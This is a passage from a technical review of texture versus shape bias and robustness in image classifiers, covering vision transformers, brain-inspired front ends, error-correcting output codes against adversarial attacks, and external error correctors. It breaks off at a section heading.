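Here, c_obs is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies alone. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5.

The result changed when Tuli and colleagues looked at which wrong label each network chose, with ResNet now closer to people than the transformer. They traced the discrepancy to answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture in the image. These made up most of the errors, but shape bias ignores them, so a transformer can have a more human shape bias than ResNet and still make mistakes that are less like people's.

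Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of almost the same size, and also found that DeiT-S had a higher shape bias on cue-conflict images. When they blacked out random patches covering half of the picture, DeiT-S was still right 70% of the time and ResNet-50 only 0.1%. One might take this as a sign that the transformer fills in a whole object from the remaining parts.

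But the transformers also kept their accuracy better than convolutional networks when Naseer and colleagues shuffled the image patches, and a transformer without position vectors still performed reasonably well. A classifier that depended on global shape should lose accuracy when parts of the image are moved. These networks seem to use evidence from anywhere in the image and to depend only partly on its position, which makes them closer to BagNet than the theory of attention would suggest. A configural test is a better way to check whether a network relies on global shape than cue-conflict images are.

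Transformers also rely on texture. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021), a standard ViT had a texture accuracy of 71.7% on cue-conflict images, and extra training with scrambled pictures as negative examples lowered this only to 66.5%. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that ViTs with 32-pixel patches classified more cue-conflict images by shape than ViTs with 16-pixel patches, although the latter had higher ordinary accuracy. Larger patches may preserve more of an object's form before any attention takes place.

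It is hard to tell how much of the transformers' advantage comes from their design, because they are usually trained differently. DeiT's standard training heavily distorts pictures, blends pairs of them and erases random rectangles, which prepares it well for a test with missing patches. The standard ResNet-50's training alters pictures much less. Naseer and colleagues' results on corrupted images show how much this difference in training can matter. They scored errors relative to AlexNet's, which are set at 100.

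| Network | Training | Relative error under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | Ordinary pictures, heavy distortion | 54.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary pictures, mixed distortions | 65.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary pictures, standard recipe | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Restyled pictures, no added distortion | 77.3 |
| DeiT-S | Restyled pictures, no added distortion | 84.0 |

Better training alone closed about half of the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. When both networks were trained on restyled pictures without further distortion, ResNet-50 did better. This result does not clearly favour convolution, because transformers generally need more data or more distortion to train well, so identical training may put one network at a disadvantage. Tuli and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they trained their networks further on distorted pictures. They chose a schedule to suit each design, with 100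 epochs for the transformer and 5,000 for ResNet, and the shape bias of both rose. Experiments that keep the design fixed and change only the training can separate the effects of design and training better than comparisons of finished networks can.

Surveys of trained networks have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) tested 624 networks, including Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and 89 ResNets, on the cue-conflict images. Shape bias ranged from about 10% to 60% and rose with ImageNet accuracy, with a correlation of 0.45, so accuracy accounts for about a fifth of the variation in shape bias. The correlation was 0.78 within the ResNeXt family, but only 0.22 and not statistically significant within the ViT family.

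The network with the highest shape bias, above 60%, was also the most accurate. It was a very large convolutional network, an EfficientNet trained with a method called Noisy Student, which adds some 300 million unlabelled pictures and a great deal of distortion. Convolutional networks can therefore score fairly high on this test, although people score about 96%. The survey cannot show whether size, data or training method raised the score, because the more accurate networks tend to be larger and to have more data and more elaborate training.

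Oliveira and colleagues also examined the layer just before the output. They showed each network pairs of pictures with the same shape but different textures, or the reverse, and measured how strongly the units' responses correlated across each pair. The share of the layer attributed to shape correlated with accuracy at 0.57 and with shape bias at 0.66, so the cue-conflict score reflects something about the network's internal activity as well as its answers. The shares for shape and texture correlated with each other at −0.91, which may partly reflect competition between the two. But part of this correlation comes from the method, because the shares for shape, texture and everything else must add up to 100%, and the third share hardly varied.

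### A first stage modelled on the eye and the visual cortex

A different approach keeps most of the network but replaces its first layers with a model of the primate primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared 30 convolutional networks with recordings from 102 neurons in V1 of macaque monkeys. The better a network's activity predicted the neurons' responses, the better it withstood weak adversarial attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. Leaving out the adversarially trained networks lowered the correlation to 0.73.

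They then built VOneNet, whose first stage has fixed weights that training cannot change. It uses Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade towards the edges. In its simplest form, such a filter is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ),

where x′ and y′ are positions measured along the filter's own axes, σ sets its size, f the fineness of the stripes and φ their offset. VOneNet draws these settings from measurements of real V1 neurons. Half of its 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond to a stripe or an edge at a particular position. The other half imitate complex cells by combining two filters a quarter of a stripe-cycle apart, so that the response changes little if the edge moves slightly. The stage then adds random noise whose variance equals the strength of each response, roughly as in real neurons, and an ordinary trainable network does the rest.

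With ResNet-50 as that network, VOneNet raised accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 51.1%. Adversarial training reached 52.3% but lowered clean accuracy more, to 62.4%, compared with 71.7% for VOneNet and 75.6% for the original. On corrupted pictures, VOneNet raised accuracy only from 38.8% to 40.0%. Most of the protection depended on the noise. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 points and slightly raised accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures. But adding noise at the same point in an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the benefit, so the filters contributed too. When Dapello and colleagues turned off the noise only during the attack, more than half of the gain remained, apparently because training with the noise had made the later layers less sensitive to small changes.

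These first experiments tested reliability but not texture reliance. There was no strong reason to expect texture reliance to change, because Gabor filters are local and respond to a zebra's stripes as readily as to its outline. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) put a model of the retina in front of the V1 stage. On a small version of ImageNet, the two stages together raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted pictures by 18.1% of its original value, compared with 10.3% for the V1 stage alone. The study did not include a cue-conflict test, so it did not measure texture reliance either.

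The following year they did. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, moved to full ImageNet and refined the new stage, which represents the retina and the relay station between the eye and the cortex. It first subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel and divides by that average. A pixel of 120 in a picture with an average of 100 becomes 0.2, and it is still 0.2 if the light doubles. Next come filters that subtract a broad surround from a narrow centre:

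w(r) = exp(−r² / r_c²) − (k_s / k_c) exp(−r² / r_s²),

where r is the distance from the middle of the filter, r_c and r_s are the widths of centre and surround, and k_s/k_c is their relative strength. These filters respond weakly to uniform areas and strongly to local differences. The stage then divides each response by a measure of the contrast nearby and adds noise.

| Network | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Under attack | Under corruption | New kinds of image | Clean pictures |
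|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 8.3% | 38.8% | 33.4% | 75.4% |
| With V1 stage | 31.6% | 26.1% | 40.4% | 37.1% | 72.9% |
| With retina and V1 stages | 48.9% | 28.3% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 70.4% |

All three networks were trained on the same photographs, so this is better evidence for an effect of design than the comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks. It supports Kayyam's view that design influences which cues a network uses, but not the case against convolution, because the added stages are banks of small convolutional filters.

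The higher shape bias may also overstate how much better these networks recognise shapes. Shape bias rose by 30 points from the first row to the last, but accuracy on restyled photographs of 16 broad categories rose only from 36.3% to 38.6%, and accuracy on black-and-white sketches fell from 23.3% to 22.7%. Shape bias can rise because a network gives fewer texture answers, even if it recognises hardly any more shapes.

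When Piper and colleagues removed the pathway that carries colour and fine detail from the new stage, shape bias rose to 77.8%, while accuracy fell to 34.9% on corrupted pictures and 60.7% on clean ones. The extra shape bias did not make the network more reliable, since it kept 57% of its clean accuracy under corruption, compared with 60% for the complete version and 51% for ResNet-50.

Training helped more than the new stages against corruption. Training with PRIME, a set of random distortions, raised the plain ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted pictures to 52.6%, and adding both stages raised it only to 53.2%. The stages were more useful against attacks, raising accuracy from 14.3% to 30.7% with the same training. Designers concerned mainly with fog and blur therefore have little reason to accept the stages' lower accuracy on clean pictures, though it may be worth accepting for protection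 against attacks.

A more recent variant models the electrical connections between the eye's light-sensitive cells. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) places a fixed filter derived from this network of cells in front of several common classifiers and reports significantly better resistance to various attacks. These results don't show whether the filter changes how much the classifiers rely on texture.

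### Keeping only the strongest responses

Activity in V1 is also sparse. Recordings from macaques suggest that only four to six neurons in a thousand respond strongly to any one natural image. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* imitates this by keeping the K largest responses in each map of a convolutional layer and setting the rest to zero. In a map of 28 by 28 positions, keeping the top 20% leaves about 157 of the 784 responses.

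Texture produces many moderate responses spread over a surface, while a distinctive part such as an eye tends to produce a few strong ones. Removing the weaker responses should therefore remove more texture than structure. The researchers checked this by generating pictures to match the internal activity of VGG-16. When they left out the strongest responses, most of the recognisable structure disappeared and the texture remained.

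They then applied the cut to AlexNet and VGG-16 without retraining either. On the cue-conflict images, keeping only the top 10% or 20% of activations gave these old networks a shape bias at least as high as that of the leading transformers in the comparison, though results varied widely between categories. The effect is striking for a step that adds no weights or data. But deleting most of a trained network's activity could easily produce more answers that match neither cue, and the shape-bias score would not reflect them.

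A second experiment avoids that problem by measuring plain accuracy. The researchers trained ResNet-18 with and without the cut on two sets of ten ImageNet categories, then tested it on photographs in which style transfer had replaced the original texture. The cut raised accuracy from 49.3% to 55.4% on the first set and from 52.4% to 59.7% on the second. It also raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by about two points. However, ten categories chosen for their distinctive shapes make an easy test, and in Kayyam's later experiments the benefit of sparsity disappeared on textured digits and clothing. The earlier study measured resistance only to misleading texture, not to corruption or attack.

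### Feedback that corrects earlier layers

In the networks described so far, signals travel once from the picture to the label. According to predictive coding, a theory from neuroscience, higher areas of the brain constantly predict the activity of lower ones, and the brain uses the differences between prediction and activity to revise both. *Predify* (2021) adds this kind of feedback to existing classifiers. Its software takes a trained network and a list of layers to connect, and generates a version with feedback. *Predify* applied this method to VGG-16 and to EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network.

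The first pass is the same as in the original network. Afterwards, each connected layer updates its activity e_n repeatedly:

e_n(t+1) = β f_n(e_{n−1}(t+1)) + λ d_n(t) + (1 − β − λ) e_n(t) − α ∇ε_{n−1}(t).

The first term is the usual forward signal from the layer below. The second is d_n, the prediction from the layer above, and the third is the layer's own activity from the previous round. The last term shifts e_n in the direction that would reduce ε_{n−1}, the squared error of the layer's prediction of the activity below it. The constants β, λ and α set the strength of each influence. The feedback weights are trained on ordinary photographs to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above, and the original forward weights stay unchanged.

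Suppose noise has pushed a unit's response from 1.0 to 1.6, while the layer above still predicts 1.0. With β and λ both at 0.3, and leaving aside the last term, the next value is 0.3 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 1.42. If the forward signal and the prediction stay the same, the response settles at 1.3, which removes half of the disturbance. A higher λ would remove more, but it would make the unit less responsive to what is in the picture.

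This error correction is built into the design and works on internal activity, without needing to know that the final label is wrong. *Predify* reports that it made both networks more reliable under corruption and attack. The correction's usefulness depends on the later layers being less disturbed than the earlier ones. If the disturbance has already led the later layers to the wrong class, as a successful attack does, their predictions can reinforce the mistake.

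A network that resisted noise better would not necessarily rely less on texture. The feedback is trained to reconstruct all of the earlier activity, including the part that represents fur or scales, so the procedure does not favour outlines. *Predify* tested reliability and does not show whether feedback reduces the reliance on texture.

The nearest evidence comes from CORnet-S, a network with four stages named after areas of the visual cortex. It passes signals through some stages several times but does not predict earlier activity. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans*, gave it the cue-conflict test and found that it behaved much like ResNet-50, with no human-like shape bias. Repeated processing modelled on the brain was not enough to change which cue the network followed.

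## Giving each class an error-correcting code

Capsules, attention and brain-like stages change how a network processes a picture, while an error-correcting output code changes only the form of its answer. The idea comes from communications, where a sender adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if noise flips a few bits. In 1995, Dietterich and Bakiri applied it to classification in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*. They found that it made decision trees and the small neural networks of the time more accurate on new examples across a wide range of tasks. Researchers became interested in codes as a defence against adversarial perturbations much later.

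### Codewords and the nearest match

An ordinary classifier has one output per class. A coded classifier instead gives each class a codeword, which is a string of bits, and learns to predict the bits. Each bit splits the classes into two groups, which can be arbitrary. For example, one bit might be 1 for cats, clocks and trucks and 0 for everything else. The classifier compares its predicted string with every codeword and chooses the class whose codeword differs from it in the fewest places.

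The number of places in which two strings differ is their Hamming distance. Let d be the smallest distance between any two codewords, and suppose that t of the predicted bits are wrong. The predicted string is then t places from the right codeword and at least d − t places from every other. The right codeword is the nearest as long as t is less than d − t, so the code is certain to correct up to

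⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋

wrong bits, where the brackets mean rounding down. The usual way of labelling classes is itself a code, with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for all the others. Any two of its codewords differ in two places, so d is 2 and the code corrects nothing.

Hadamard codes do much better, and they are easy to build. The construction starts with the codewords 11 and 10. Each round turns every codeword into two new ones, one by writing it twice and the other by writing it once and then again with every bit reversed. The first round gives 1111, 1100, 1010 and 1001, any two of which differ in exactly two places. Two more rounds give 16 codewords of 16 bits, every pair at distance 8. Plotkin's bound shows that no 16-bit code for ten classes can have a larger minimum distance. A distance of 8 means that the classifier can get any three bits wrong and still name the right class.

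How much that helps depends on whether the bits go wrong together. Suppose that each of the 16 bits is wrong on 5% of pictures, independently of the others. The chance that more than three are wrong is

1 − Σ_{t=0}^{3} C(16, t) · 0.05^t · 0.95^(16−t) ≈ 0.007,

where C(16, t) is the number of ways to choose t bits out of 16. An error rate of 5% per bit therefore becomes at most about 0.7% for the class. But if the same 5% of pictures make all 16 bits fail at once, the code gains nothing and the error rate stays at 5%.

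### A strong result and its re-evaluation

Verma and Swami argued in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that codes would make a network harder to attack. With the usual labels, an attacker can change the answer by altering a single class score enough. Softmax adds to the problem because it assigns high confidence almost everywhere except where two scores are nearly equal. With well-separated codewords, the attacker has to change many outputs at once.

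They wrote the bits as +1 and −1 and computed the probability of class k as

p_k = max(σ(z) · C_k, 0) / Σ_i max(σ(z) · C_i, 0).

Here z is the list of the network's raw outputs, σ is a function that maps each output to a value between −1 and 1, and C_k is the codeword of class k. The dot product counts agreements minus disagreements, weighted by the network's confidence in each bit. If the outputs match a 16-bit Hadamard codeword exactly, that class scores 16 and has probability 1, and every other class scores 0. With three bits fully reversed, the right class scores 10 and no other class can score more than 6. With four reversed, another class can tie with the right one at 8.

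Verma and Swami recognized that errors in different bits tend to coincide, and wrote that such correlations "reduce the effective Hamming distance" between codewords. They therefore split the bits among four networks that share no weights, each producing a quarter of the codeword. But a Hadamard code of this kind is guaranteed to correct errors only if fewer than a quarter of the bits are wrong, so the guarantee fails if one network gets all its bits wrong.

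They tested the scheme on CIFAR-10, with perturbations that changed each pixel by at most about eight brightness levels out of 255, and with mild random noise.

| Network | Clean pictures | Under attack, as reported | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual labels, softmax | 86.4% | 7.0% | 81.5% |
| 16-bit code, one network | 86.6% | 9.9% | 83.2% |
| 16-bit code, separate networks | 88.8% | 51.5% | 84.2% |
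| 32-bit code, separate networks | 89.1% | 57.4% | 86.9% |
| 64-bit code, separate networks | 89.6% | 60.1% | 87.5% |
| Usual labels, adversarial training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 85.6% |

On these figures, the 32-bit version beat adversarial training by ten points and was slightly more accurate on clean images. The code made almost no difference in a single network, and nearly all of the reported gain appeared when separate networks produced the bits.

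In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated thirteen published defences, including this one. Its accuracy under attack fell from 57% to under 5% with perturbations of the same size. The original test had searched for damaging changes to the image by calculating how each pixel affects the network's error. The last steps of the coded network's arithmetic were so numerically unstable that this calculation guided the search poorly, and the search missed damaging changes that did exist.

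The published results gave reason to doubt the coded network's robustness. On handwritten digits, it seemed to keep nearly 40% accuracy against perturbations large enough to turn every picture a uniform grey. No classifier can recognise a digit in a grey square, so the true accuracy was at most 10%, the rate for guessing. Verma and Swami had cited the same results as evidence that the protection was real, because accuracy fell steeply as the perturbations grew. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a defence needs a test strong enough to break it if it can be broken, not that codes are worthless.

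Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) independently reached a similar verdict in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*. They gave each bit its own branch of the network after six shared layers, and called the gain in security "quite limited". Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class succeeded on 98.6% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 93.3% of the traffic signs, with changes only about a fifth to a half larger than those that fooled an ordinary network. They also disputed Verma and Swami's other claim, that a coded network would be unsure about attacked pictures. Attacked pictures could receive an average confidence of 0.993, compared with 0.908 for clean ones.

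The re-evaluations do not affect the results in the random-noise column, which do not depend on any search. However, these results are little evidence that the codes themselves help. The ordinary network lost 4.9 points of accuracy to noise, and the 32-bit version lost 2.2. But a single network with the usual labels and Verma and Swami's decoding formula lost only 2.6 with no redundancy, while the 16-bit version with separate networks lost 4.6.

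### Making the bits fail separately

One way to reduce correlated errors is to choose a code whose bits divide the classes differently. Song, Kang and Tay (2019), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, pointed out that a large Hamming distance does not ensure this, so an attacker may still be able to fool most of the bits at once. Suppose that, across three classes, one bit has the values 1, 0, 0 and another has the values 0, 1, 1. The two bits never agree, but both separate the first class from the other two, so an image that fools one is likely to fool the other.

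They therefore looked for codes that keep both the codewords and the groupings far apart. For the groupings they used the variation of information,

VI(m, n) = H(m) + H(n) − 2 I(m, n),

where H is the information in one bit's grouping of the classes and I is the information the two groupings share. For two bits that each split four classes in half, this comes to 2 if the splits cut across each other and to 0 if one is the reverse of the other. The networks for all the bits also train together, with an added term that rewards each for building features that are uninformative to the others.

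Song and colleagues reported that their design was up to 17.4 points more accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's, with about a fifth as many weights. Combining their code with adversarial training gave about 18 points more accuracy than adversarial training alone. The first comparison is now much weaker evidence of robustness, because the accuracy of Verma and Swami's design falls below 5% under better tests.

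Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, tested independence directly. They kept the codes and varied how many bits shared one feature extractor, the early layers that turn the picture into features. They then ran several tests, some modelled on those of Tramèr and colleagues. The table gives the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy across these tests, with the same limit on pixel changes as before.

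| Codeword length | Four bits share an extractor | Two bits share an extractor | Every bit has its own network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| 32 bits | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| 64 bits | 5.6% | 12.0% | 23.6% |

Independence accounts for most of the differences here. When each bit had its own network, quadrupling the code length did not help, even though the code could then tolerate 15 wrong bits instead of three. Philippon and Gagné suggest that the groupings in their longer codes were less distinct. Sixteen independent networks that all learned the ordinary ten-class task and pooled their answers fell to 0% accuracy, so each bit must also group the classes differently. Every model's accuracy fell to about zero as the perturbations grew, as it should if the search for perturbations is working.

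They also counted how many bits were wrong on each attacked picture. When bits shared extractors, the most common count was the code's full minimum distance, which is 8 for the 16-bit code. This count would be expected if the extractors produced features of another class and all the bits then matched that class's code. With separate networks, the counts spread out towards 4, the smallest number of wrong bits that can defeat the code. This is the clearest evidence that correlated errors, rather than too little redundancy, had limited the earlier designs.

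The protection is real, but accuracy under attack is only 26.4%, and reaching it takes 16 networks. Adversarial training raised it further. Song and colleagues had computed the training perturbations against the whole set of networks, but four wrong bits are enough to fool a 16-bit code, so these perturbations leave many of the networks unchallenged. Philippon and Gagné computed them separately for each bit and reached 41.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 34.2% for the older method, with a clean accuracy of 80.7%. A stronger version reached 44.2% under attack but lowered clean accuracy to 75.2%.

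These numbers are no better than the 47.0% under attack and 87.1% on clean pictures that Verma and Swami measured for adversarial training without a code. The comparison is rough because that network was much larger and was put through fewer tests. Still, it gives no reason to think a code adds much to adversarial training of a good network.

In *Contrastive ECOC*, Chou and Chen (2025) learn the codewords from data. They first train a network to give similar outputs for two distorted copies of the same picture, then use the average output for each class as its codeword. Penalties keep the codewords apart and the bits uncorrelated. Against a many-step attack on CIFAR-10, their three versions kept 2.4%, 3.2% and 14.5% accuracy, compared with 0% for a standard network. On traffic signs, the version most robust to attack had a clean accuracy of only 57.9%, down from 92%. Chou and Chen did not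 test attacks adapted to coded outputs, so the accuracies under attack may be too high.

Codes may be more useful for detecting errors than for correcting them. A code with distance 8 can correct only three wrong bits but can detect up to seven, because seven changes cannot turn one codeword into another. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, use this in networks that label every pixel of a street scene or locate the objects in it. Their decoder finds the mixture of codewords closest to the predicted bits, and the remaining mismatch measures how far the bits contradict one another. They classify an image with an unusual amount of mismatch as disturbed. They report detection at least as good as that of earlier methods, from a single pass through the network and with little or no loss of accuracy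 on clean data. Detection doesn't supply the right answer, so that requires an external corrector. Detection also fails if an attack flips exactly the bits that separate two classes, because the result is a valid codeword with no mismatch. *HiER-BLS* (2026) instead applies output codes to errors in a model's own weights.

### Why a longer code stops helping

Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) study this limit in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*. They treat each bit as a probability estimate with random noise added to its log-odds, and ask how many more errors a coded classifier makes than the best possible classifier.

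When the noise in each bit is independent, distance is very effective. Only the bits in which two codewords differ can help to tell their classes apart. The evidence from those bits adds up in proportion to the distance d, while their combined noise grows only with its square root. Suppose that each such bit carries half as much evidence as noise. The chance that a given rival beats the right class is then 15.9% at distance 4, 2.3% at distance 16 and 0.1% at distance 36. For a broad family of codes with M classes, Kumoi and colleagues proved that the excess error is at most

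(M − 1) · e^(−κd),

where κ depends on the noise and on how clear-cut the pictures are.

Shared noise can be harmless or fatal to this result. If something pushes all the bits towards 1 by the same amount, and every codeword has the same number of 1s, then every class gains equally and the disturbance cancels out. The trouble comes from noise attached to a class, such as a spurious sign of an elephant that shifts every bit in whose grouping the elephant appears. For codes whose codewords are all equally far apart and have equally many 1s, the distance that matters is then

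d_eff = d / (σ₀² + σ_c² d / 2),

where σ₀² is the variance of the independent noise and σ_c² that of the noise attached to each class. With values of 0.6 and 0.2, codes at distances 6, 12 and 24 have effective distances of 5, 6.7 and 8. No code can get past 10, however long it is, so some excess error always remains.

Kumoi and colleagues then trained simple bit classifiers on features from a ResNet-50. For 12 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the excess error fell from 5.1 percentage points at distance 1 to 0.09 at distance 85, with little improvement beyond a distance of about 36. One code was slightly less accurate than another despite having 2.5 to 4.5 times the distance. When they repeated that comparison with the true probabilities known, the longer code's average effective distance was at most 4% greater, and noise attached to classes accounted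 for most of the correlation between bits. Their model explains why the extra bits didn't help, but it predicted about six times the loss of accuracy they observed.

Redundancy still reduces errors up to that point. With 256 ImageNet classes, the shortest code, which has eight bits and no redundancy, misclassified 87.1% of pictures. A highly redundant code misclassified 12.8%, compared with 15.6% for a conventional classifier on the same features, but it needed 32,640 bit classifiers.

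### Whether codes address texture

Misleading texture closely resembles noise tied to a class. Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict test includes a cat with elephant skin. Suppose a classifier uses 16-bit Hadamard codewords, and every bit depends on the same texture-sensitive features. The codewords for "cat" and "elephant" match in eight places and differ in the other eight. If the features indicate an elephant, every bit takes the elephant's value, so eight bits are wrong and the code can correct only three. The predicted string is exactly the codeword for "elephant", so the decoder returns that answer with full confidence and a consistency check detects no error.

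This is only an inference from how codes work, because none of these studies of coded outputs reports a test on restyled or cue-conflict images. The nearest evidence is Philippon and Gagné's count of wrong bits, which shows the same pattern under attack when bits share features.

Separate networks for each bit might help less here than they do against attacks. An adversarial perturbation depends on a network's particular weights, so a change that fools one network may not affect another. But any network can learn elephant skin as a cue from the same photographs, whatever grouping of classes it predicts, so sixteen separately trained networks could all rely on it.

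A code could correct the error if enough of its bits came from networks that used other cues. In the example, five of the eight deciding bits would have to follow the cat's shape, because the code tolerates only three wrong ones. To test this, one could train some of the bit networks on restyled pictures or silhouettes and count the wrong bits on cue-conflict images. The resistance to texture would come from those networks' training, though, since the code only combines their answers. It would fail whenever networks that relied on texture supplied more than half of the deciding bits.

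## Correcting a network that is already trained

An output code must be chosen before training, but many classifiers are already in use, and their owners may want to fix mistakes without retraining from scratch. They can add a corrector, retrain only the last layer, change how one layer responds to a chosen pattern, or adjust the network to the images it receives in use.

### The case for an external corrector

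Alexander Gorban, Ivan Tyukin and colleagues have worked on correctors since 2016. In *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning*, Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) make the case for correctors. They argue that every AI system will always make errors, because no training set covers everything that can happen in the world. Retraining a large system for each error is expensive, and preserving its existing abilities requires the whole original training set. Even then, retraining can create an unpredictable number of new errors. They conclude that a repair should be quick and leave the original system intact. A corrector changes none of the network's weights, so the owner can remove it to restore the original network.

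A corrector consists of an error detector and a replacement rule. The detector judges whether the network's answer is probably wrong. It can use the picture, the network's internal activity and the answer itself, and it learns from known errors and a larger collection of correct answers. When the detector flags an answer, the rule supplies a new one. If a network mistakes buses in snow for snowploughs, for example, the detector would learn what internal activity accompanies these mistakes, and the rule would change "snowplough" to "bus". Most of the theory concerns the detector, because the rule depends on the task.

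*Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) adds that a corrector should learn in a single calculation and that later corrections should not undo earlier ones. Correctors can therefore form a chain, with each one correcting the combined system of the network and all earlier correctors.

The argument that retraining takes too much time and computation is strongest for a rare, urgent error in a very large system. It is weaker when thousands of errors share a cause, because removing the cause could fix them all. It also assumes that the alternative to correction is full retraining, but retraining just the last layer of an ImageNet network takes only minutes.

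### Why a simple detector can be enough

The detector is usually Fisher's linear discriminant, a method from 1936 that compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Each image becomes a list of n numbers, such as the activity of one of the network's layers. The designer shifts the lists so that their average is zero, drops directions in which they hardly vary, and whitens the rest, which means rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally.

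Let x be the resulting vector for an image that the network got wrong, and y the vector for one that it got right. In the simplest version, the detector separates the two if the dot product x · y is smaller than x · x. It fails if x lies inside the ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the data to y. If all the vectors lie within a distance of 1 from the centre, that ball has a radius of at most ½, so in n dimensions it fills at most 1/2ⁿ of the available volume.

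Now suppose that x is equally likely to fall anywhere in the large ball. The chance that it is not separable from one given y is then at most 1/2ⁿ, and for M other images the chances add up to at most

M / 2ⁿ.

For a million images in 50 dimensions, this upper bound on the probability is about 10⁻⁹. In 20 dimensions it is 0.95, and in 10 dimensions it is 977, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Gorban and colleagues point out that only the new point has to be uniformly distributed, while the million others can lie anywhere in the ball.

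An earlier paper gives a different bound. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, assume that all the points are independent and uniform, and limit the chance of failure to

rⁿ + ½(M − 1)(1 − r²)^(n/2),

where r is any number between 0 and 1. The first term is the chance that the new point falls within a distance r of the centre. The second limits the chance that some other point reaches further than r in the new point's direction. For a million points in 50 dimensions, the best choice of r is about 0.8, which gives roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵. This is some 20,000 times weaker than the 2018 bound, but the two are consistent, and the 2017 theorem guarantees slightly more, since r serves as a threshold with the new point on one side and all the others on the other. Gorban and Tyukin also show that, among 2.7 million random points in 100 dimensions, every point is separable from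 all the rest with a probability above 99%.

These theorems explain how a corrector can fix one error without changing a million correct answers, but they do not show that it will recognise the next error. If errors were scattered uniformly, the same geometry would separate each error from all the others, and a detector built for the first would almost never flag the second. A detector is therefore useful on new images only if errors are similar enough to form clusters.

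### Clusters and multi-correctors

The theorems allow for some unevenness in the data. In one of the 2021 examples, the density in 100 dimensions can be up to 37,600 times the uniform density, and a new point is still separable from nearly 7 × 10¹³ others with 99% probability. Tight clusters violate even this weaker assumption because they pack a large share of the images into a tiny volume. If a new error falls in a cluster of correctly classified images, it may not be linearly separable from them.

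Gorban and colleagues respond by separating whole clusters. They treat each cluster as a small ball of radius R whose centre is random. A new cluster is then separable from N others with probability above 1 − δ if

N < (δ / C) · (r / ξ)ⁿ, with ξ = 1/(2α) + R(1 + 1/α).

Here α sets how strict the separation must be, and C and r limit how unevenly the new centre can be distributed. With α and r at 0.9, C at 1 and R at 0.1, the formula allows about 92,000 clusters in 100 dimensions with 99% probability. The number of images in each cluster does not affect this limit.

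A multi-corrector consists of several simple correctors and a dispatcher, which sends each image to the corrector for the nearest cluster. In the general design, each corrector handles one cluster of errors. Gorban and colleagues instead tested a version in which they divided the correctly handled images into clusters and built one discriminant for each cluster, to separate it from the errors.

The multi-corrector was tested on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network trained on nine of the ten classes. The network took about ten hours to train on a laptop and correctly classified 84% of its training images and 73% of the test images. The first task for the multi-corrector was to recognise trucks, the class missing from the network's training. Building it with ten clusters and 20 dimensions took 1.32 seconds. Using more than about ten clusters brought little further benefit, and performance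 collapsed with 300 clusters in 300 dimensions, since each discriminant then had only about 170 images to learn from.

In the second experiment, a detector caught about 70% of the network's errors on test images and passed about 70% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 test images, the network gets about 270 wrong and 730 right, so the detector would flag about 189 errors and 219 correct answers. Since about 54% of the flagged answers would already be correct, a replacement rule would have to be right more often than that on the flagged images to raise overall accuracy. The experiment did not include a replacement rule.

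The method also had many errors to learn from, rather than one, because the network had made about 7,200 on its training images. The uniform theorem does not explain the result, because in 20 dimensions, with the threshold Gorban and colleagues used for the comparison, it guarantees separation from only about 120 points. They suggest that the method still worked because the data are clustered, which fits the improvement from using several clusters.

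### Correctors that withhold the answer

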